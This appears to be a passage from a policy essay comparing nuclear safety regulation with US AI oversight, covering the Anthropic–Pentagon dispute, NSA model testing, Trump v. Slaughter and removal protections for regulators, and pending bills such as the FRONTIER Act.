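When the administration announced its accord with AI companies on September 29, it was promoting the industry, using its products and planning to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the president supported building data centres rapidly despite local concerns, and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He had also recently launched an AI tool for the government.

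The government's role as a customer had already led to a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

Courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

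The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the appeals court's majority agreed. A developer can change how a model behaves after a customer starts using it, and a commander would not want a supplier to do that during an operation. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. But neither point requires the government to punish a company for stating its limits, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Other developers may now hesitate to insist on safety restrictions that a large customer dislikes.

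The June order makes this conflict worse because the NSA belongs to the same department as the rest of the military. The department that was in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude also decides which of Anthropic's models the testing scheme should cover. At the Lynchburg fuel factory, by contrast, the navy is the customer but the NRC decides whether the factory is safe, so a dispute over a navy contract would not change who inspects it.

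### The request to pause cryptography research

Another conflict appeared in December. *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the NSA called on December 2 for a faster switch to new encryption, after AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting systems in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

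*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, though it was unclear whether they all did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA disputes these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

There is a good case for such a request, because a company cannot lose a method it has not yet developed, and a published mathematical attack, unlike a faulty safeguard, cannot be withdrawn. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the general idea of slowing down by saying that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway and that early warnings give defenders time. They had restricted access to their findings and planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027. Whether a pause would help depends on how close other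 countries are to similar discoveries and how well the companies guard their results, and the public has little evidence about either.

The NSA's interest in encryption is complicated because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. In 2013 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that now houses CAISI, advised people to stop using one of its own standards for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. There is no sign of a similar motive in the NSA's 2026 warning. By urging everyone to replace vulnerable encryption, the NSA was giving up opportunities to read messages, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected.

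The strongest practical argument for involving the NSA, made by VandeHei, is that no other federal agency has the people and skills to attack the best models in testing. Ball writes that CAISI's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis over Mythos. A civilian regulator could not replace the NSA quickly, but it could ask the NSA for technical advice and make the safety decision itself, much as the NRC uses the Department of Energy's laboratories.

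The officials in charge of AI do not separate safety from promotion and security. Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, also leads the president's AI task force. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes his statement that cooperation with the companies was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". Both are proper aims for a government, but a safety regulator that had to serve them would find it hard to order a pause that helped a foreign competitor.

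### Secrecy and outside checks

Some secrecy about dangerous capabilities is unavoidable. A regulator that published the exact test showing a model could break into a power grid might help someone do it. But the same secrecy can hide a poor test or an unfair decision.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, this is hard to reconcile with the White House's July statement that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. A company cannot easily appeal a refusal that the government does not officially acknowledge, and it may not want to publicly criticize officials who will examine its next model.

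Secrecy weakens other checks too. Scientists cannot criticise a threshold they have never seen. Members of Congress outside a few committees may not know what to ask, and competitors cannot find out whether officials treated them equally. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that a secret benchmark, combined with a say in who gets early access, lets officials favour some companies over others.

Secrecy has been a problem in nuclear regulation even for civilian safety. In 1965 the AEC decided not to publish an update of its study of how much damage a large reactor accident could do. It released the papers in 1973 after a freedom-of-information request. The study contained no weapons secrets, but its results would have embarrassed an agency that promoted reactors.

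The NRC now tells the public that it has inspected a plant's defences and whether it found problems, but withholds the specific weaknesses. An AI regulator could likewise publish how many models it had delayed, for how long, and for what general type of danger. ARI proposes something similar for automated research, with confidential filings, public summaries on safety and oversight, and periodic reports that combine the companies' figures. A court or a congressional committee with security clearance could examine the withheld details. These checks would show how often the regulator refused to approve a model, though they would not reveal every bad decision.

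### AI's demand for power and the NRC

The AI industry also affects nuclear regulation because its data centres need electricity. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments are using this demand to justify weaker nuclear rules. They write that AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so reactors cannot meet that timetable without drastic shortcuts.

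Guerra and Khlaaf's best evidence comes from the government's own orders. One order from May 2025 cites a global race to dominate AI, and calls for 5 gigawatts of extra output from existing reactors and ten new large reactors under construction by 2030. Another directs the Department of Energy to treat AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities and to choose sites for reactors to power them. Guerra and Khlaaf connect these targets to the NRC's 18-month deadline, and to a February 2025 order that gave the White House budget office oversight of rules from previously independent agencies.

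The Department of Energy's pilot programme also lets it authorise new reactors outside the national laboratories without an NRC licence. Developers can later seek a commercial licence by a faster route, and under an October 2025 agreement the NRC is to concentrate on new risks when it reviews designs the department has approved. This arrangement is the most worrying part of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence because it gives safety decisions to a department whose job is to get reactors built.

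Guerra and Khlaaf also object to the treatment of radiation limits. Regulators generally use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. At a typical estimate of 5% per sievert, an extra millisievert for each of 10,000 people would cause:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5 fatal cancers.

A model with a safe threshold might predict no extra cancer deaths. No study could detect that difference among the roughly 2,000 people in such a group who would die of cancer anyway. Critics of the linear model point out that evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts is weak and that cells can repair some damage. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have considered those arguments and still recommend the linear model because the alternatives lack good human data at low doses.

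Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to reconsider the model and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about dose limits. Both departments want more reactors, and since the evidence cannot settle the question, the answer depends partly on who makes the judgement. In July 2026, the NRC proposed to stop requiring doses to be as low as reasonably achievable. The proposal kept numerical limits but moved in the direction Guerra and Khlaaf had feared.

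The case for faster licensing does not depend on AI. In 2019, before the present demand for data centres, Congress ordered the NRC to modernise its reviews, and in 2024 it passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. Reactors also produce little air pollution. By one widely used estimate, based mostly on European data, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing that much coal power could prevent nearly 200 deaths annually. A licensing delay that prolongs coal use without making the reactor safer could therefore lead to avoidable deaths.

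That benefit is less certain when a reactor supplies a new data centre, because the reactor may add to the electricity supply without replacing any coal plant. The reactor still helps if the data centre would otherwise run on power from gas or coal. Guerra and Khlaaf do not oppose nuclear power in general and accept that it could help reduce carbon emissions, but they doubt that the public should bear extra risk mainly for the benefit of AI companies.

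AI is one of several reasons for the pressure on the NRC, and Guerra and Khlaaf probably give it too much weight. They are more convincing about the change in who approves reactors. The NRC could meet a shorter deadline with more staff or better methods and still refuse an unsafe design, but it cannot refuse a pilot reactor that the Department of Energy has authorised without seeking its approval.

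## Appointments, removal and the regulator's place in government

The NRC can refuse a reactor that it still reviews only if a majority of its commissioners vote to do so. A commissioner who could lose the job over one vote has an incentive to approve. The rules on appointing and dismissing commissioners are meant to remove that incentive. These rules do not depend on the technology, so the obstacle to copying them for AI in the United States is constitutional law.

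### Slow turnover at the NRC

NRC members serve staggered terms, with one ending each June 30. Unless members die, resign or are dismissed, a president who takes office in January fills one seat each summer and needs almost two and a half years to appoint a majority of three.

No more than three members may come from one party, so the other party has members inside the regulator. They cannot stop the majority, but they see the same files, can publish a dissent and can warn Congress.

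Staggered terms and the party limit both depend on removal protection. Staggered terms delay a president only if sitting members cannot be dismissed freely. The party limit caps one party at three of the five seats but does not require anyone to fill the other two, so a president who could dismiss members freely could remove everyone from the other party and leave their seats empty. The remaining three would satisfy the party limit and form a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to vote.

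### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On June 13, 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. The White House cited none of the causes listed in the 1974 Act. A spokesperson said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The sitting chairman's term also ended that month. The NRC then had only three members until the Senate confirmed him again four weeks later. In September, two Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee they thought Trump might dismiss them too.

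It is hard to show that Hanson's dismissal changed any particular safety decision, because a commissioner who votes a certain way to keep their job will not record that reason. But after the dismissal, the other commissioners knew that the law's list of grounds for removal might not protect them.

Executive Order 14300, signed three weeks before the dismissal, gave the White House a different kind of control by requiring the NRC to rewrite its regulations with the president's budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project. It also reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that reviews applications, to the minimum the law requires. The February 2025 order that put independent agencies' rules under White House review also requires the NRC to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation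 of the law.

These orders mostly affect general rules and how the agency works. White House officials do not review votes on individual plants in advance, but the threat of dismissal applies to those votes too.

### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's decision came from a case about a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect FTC members from dismissal without cause.

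On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled against her by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts's argument has four main steps:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed.
2. No president can do this alone, so other officials exercise the power on the president's behalf. The president can be responsible for them only if he can dismiss them.
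3. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, and the Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* in 1926.
4. The 1935 decision made an exception because it treated the FTC as having no executive power. Today the FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues under about 80 statutes, so the exception cannot cover it.

The majority then overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on that decision for decades when it designed agencies, and that courts should let Congress protect officials from removal where this was reasonable. The majority answered that this test would have no limit, since Congress could use it to take the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

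Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same history differently. In a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, an online political encyclopedia, she wrote that the Constitution's text, long practice and the Court's precedents all allow Congress to limit the grounds for dismissal. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report that she listed nuclear energy among the subjects Congress wanted to keep "at a distance from partisan politics". She expected dozens of commissions, including the NRC, to become purely executive agencies.

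The majority thought the Constitution had already settled how officials answer to the president. The dissenters believed it left Congress, and the earlier presidents who signed the laws, free to give some officials more independence.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court decided by five votes to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the administration had claimed a cause for dismissing Cook but had not let her argue her case. Roberts relied partly on a "long tradition" of keeping monetary policy apart from the president, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The law firm Jones Day (2026) calls the governors' protection from removal narrow, and points out that the decision leaves open how much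 executive power the Federal Reserve can use while its governors keep that protection.

An AI commission would struggle to use the Federal Reserve's exception. The Court traced the Fed's special position to the first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. AI has no similar tradition, and neither does nuclear safety, which has had a separate regulator since 1975.

### What remains open for the NRC

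The Court's case concerned only the FTC, so the NRC's removal protection remains in statute. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, made the same point to Clark and colleagues about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets. A president would have to dismiss a commissioner, and the commissioner would have to sue, before a court could rule on the protection.

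The NRC commissioners' protection from dismissal looks unlikely to survive. The NRC's law lists the same causes for dismissal as the FTC's, and the NRC also makes binding rules, issues orders and imposes fines. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president may now dismiss the heads of many other agencies at will. The justices left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, so the NRC's best argument is that its licensing hearings resemble the work of a court. But Slaughter lost even though the FTC also decided cases itself.

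Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Anyone drafting an AI law today knows this and can limit the regulator's powers from the start.

### The case for presidential control

Roberts's reasoning is also an argument about good government, because voters have no one to punish for the approval of a dangerous reactor unless the president controls the commission that approved it. According to the Court's official summary of the ruling, agencies shielded from the president often become more subservient to Congress. That is a danger for a safety regulator, since a senator whose state expects a new plant can press the agency without being responsible for its decisions.

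The argument for having an elected official answer for a regulator's decisions is stronger for AI than for nuclear power, because stopping a leading model can affect military planning, foreign relations and a large part of the stock market.

It is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose each of the 94 American reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the NRC's benchmark. Over a four-year presidential term, the chance of at least one such accident is

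1 − e^(−94 × 4 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 3.7%.

A president who pressed the NRC into decisions that doubled the risk would raise this to about 7%. That president would still have about a 93% chance of leaving office without an accident, having already taken the credit for cheaper and faster construction. Voters would usually punish only the unlucky presidents, and sometimes a successor who had done nothing wrong. They would also need to know what the president had done, and a private telephone call to a commissioner would leave them little evidence.

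Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, thinks the ruling makes energy regulators more likely to give in to such pressure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal during his first term, but she told Clark and colleagues that she strongly doubted it would resist again.

### Appointment rules in Britain, France and Japan

Other countries protect their nuclear regulators without any help from American constitutional law.

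In Britain, a government minister appoints the chair of the Office for Nuclear Regulation and can remove the chair on grounds such as unfitness or long absence. Under the Energy Act 2013, the minister can give the regulator general directions but cannot tell it how to decide a particular case, except for reasons of national security. This rule protects the regulator's decisions rather than the chair's job, and it would suit an AI regulator equally well.

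Written grounds for dismissal do not always protect a regulator's chair when ministers want a new one. In January 2025 the chair of Britain's competition regulator stepped down after ministers decided that he was not doing enough for economic growth. Because he agreed to go, they did not need to prove misconduct. They appointed a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair.

In France, the president of the republic chooses three of the nuclear safety authority's five commissioners, including the chair, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament choose one each. Parliamentary committees can block the nominee for chair by a three-fifths vote. Commissioners serve a single six-year term, cannot be reappointed, and can lose office early only on narrow grounds such as incapacity or a serious breach of duty.

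Japan's prime minister appoints the five members of the Nuclear Regulation Authority to five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. Dismissing a member for incapacity or misconduct requires the same consent. Members can serve again, so the government can also influence the authority by choosing whom to reappoint. In 2014, when the first short terms ended, a seismologist whom the power companies had found too strict left the authority. One of the two new members was a nuclear engineer who had received money from nuclear businesses.

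Limiting commissioners to a single term, as France does, prevents the president from using reappointment to influence them, and it raises no constitutional problem. Congress could adopt this rule for an AI commission now, although without removal protection the president could still dismiss commissioners before their terms ended.

### Where the AI bodies sit

None of the three main public AI bodies has a head with protection like that in France or Japan.

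| Body | Who appoints its head | Who can dismiss the head | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | President, with the Senate's consent | President; the listed causes are probably unenforceable | Yes |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (UK) | Minister | Minister, on listed grounds | Yes |
| Nuclear safety authority (France) | President, unless parliament objects | Possible only on narrow grounds | Yes |
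| Nuclear Regulation Authority (Japan) | Prime minister, with parliament's consent | Prime minister, usually with parliament's consent | Yes |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AISI | Science ministry | Science ministry, under civil service rules | No |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | No |

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and its director is a senior official whom the Commission can move or retire. The power to demand documents or fine a developer belongs to the Commission as a whole. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the office is better protected from those governments than an ordinary ministry would be. It has no such protection from the commissioners, who also want a strong European AI industry. Some of the office's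 staff work to support that industry, an arrangement closer to the AEC's than to the NRC's.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has its own statute, so a minister can change their purpose without asking the legislature. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and narrowed the institute's work to match. Four months later the US Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the name of the body that became CAISI.

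CAISI's parent department is much stronger, as the June export order against Anthropic showed, but CAISI's testers cannot use that power themselves.

### The bills in Congress

The first large bipartisan proposal of 2026, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law. The Secretary of Commerce would have appointed its director, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a more focused bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

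The FRONTIER Act regulates companies in tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys. A "large" developer, which has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register. A "very large" developer, with $10 billion of spending, must also retain a licensed private evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation.

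The bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the evaluators. The summary describes no protection against removal. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which NRC commissioners need. *Slaughter* did not affect the Senate's power to reject nominees, so the bill omits a protection that is still available.

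Only the Secretary could stop a model, and would first have to find in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Together they could last about four and a half months, nearly twice the ten weeks between two of Anthropic's leading models. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day for each violation, or $3.65 billion a year, a serious penalty even for a very large developer.

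Registration is a much weaker control. As with a licence, a large developer would need it to lawfully build or run a frontier model, but the company would only have to file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts and pay a fee. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, a thousandth of the penalty for defying an order.

Two other clauses could weaken the regulator over time. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Evaluators would also judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, so they would have to weigh economic benefits against danger, which a single safety mandate is supposed to avoid.

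In November, Trahan proposed a revision that included an Office of AI Security and government-assigned evaluators. Under the July text, a very large developer chooses its own licensed evaluator, which encourages it to look for a lenient one. Government assignment would prevent this, but it would give a politically appointed official some say over who examines which company. Choosing licensed evaluators at random would limit both problems.

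The same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check them, and create emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify who would hold that authority.

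| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints; the November revision adds an Office of AI Security | Not named |
| Removal | No protection in the official summary | Not mentioned |
| Funding | Developers' fees cover the register; developers pay for audits | Not mentioned |
| Access | Evaluators see unredacted records, staff and systems at the largest developers | Outsiders check developers' work |
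| Choice of evaluator | The developer (July); the government (November) | Not mentioned |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, for 45 and then 90 days, renewable | Emergency authority |
| State laws | Bars new state duties on the same subjects | States may go further |

Other drafts differ mainly in who they give the power to. One bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today.

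None of these proposals is law. In September, LegiScan's legislative tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under Democratic control.

### Substitutes for removal protection

A president can replace an official more easily than change a statute, so the most durable safeguard is a statutory duty that binds whoever holds the post. For example, the Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection of the public, and in 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what level of protection is adequate. That duty would remain even if a president dismissed every commissioner. The advisory committee on reactors also survived Executive Order 14300, in reduced form,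 because a statute requires it.

An AI law could similarly order the regulator to suspend a model in stated circumstances, such as when a developer denies evaluators access. A duty based on a model's behaviour would be much harder to write, because there is no agreed measure of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a published hazard scale, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards at each level. The duty could then refer to a defined hazard level, although every agency that would help set the levels also answers to the president.

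A regulator is harder to pressure when it must publish its reasons. American courts can ask a new official who reverses a decision for an explanation that fits the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require the Secretary to state the basis for each emergency order and the conditions for lifting it, and to send the order to Congress. The present federal process falls far short of that standard. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the administration's unpublished framework covers or who has access to the framework.

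Court review works much better against too much regulation than against too little. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer subject to an order could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The bill's summary describes no similar process for people who think the Secretary should have acted, and American courts rarely force an agency to use an enforcement power. The bill would require an evaluator to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary then did nothing, there would be no order for Congress or a judge to examine. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the Secretary to explain in writing, within days, why such a report did not lead to an order.

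Another possibility is to have one body assess AI models and a separate official issue orders. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power. A public body that only tested models and published results, without making rules or punishing anyone, would have a better claim to removal protection than a full regulator. The president's appointee would still decide what to do, but the findings would be public, so people could see when the appointee overruled them. The claim to protection might fail, since Sotomayor expected even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, to lose its independence. This arrangement is still safer than relying on a voluntary promise from the president, as Sunstein suggests.

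State officials are the only regulators discussed here whom a president cannot dismiss. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's elected attorney general can sue for penalties. However, state officials face political pressures of their own, and California's budget depends heavily on the technology industry. The state laws rely mostly on disclosure. They may also face legal challenges, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

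States can hardly substitute for a federal regulator in nuclear power, because federal law keeps them out of reactor safety. The FRONTIER Act would move AI in the same direction by barring states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Obernolte defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this limit on states and to the Act's lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The case for one national rule is stronger when the national regulator is independent, because if the president controls it, there is only one agency to pressure.

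Under the bill, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. It could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might also end the state's case. Congress could preserve state enforcement by letting the state's case continue until a judge had approved the federal settlement as adequate.
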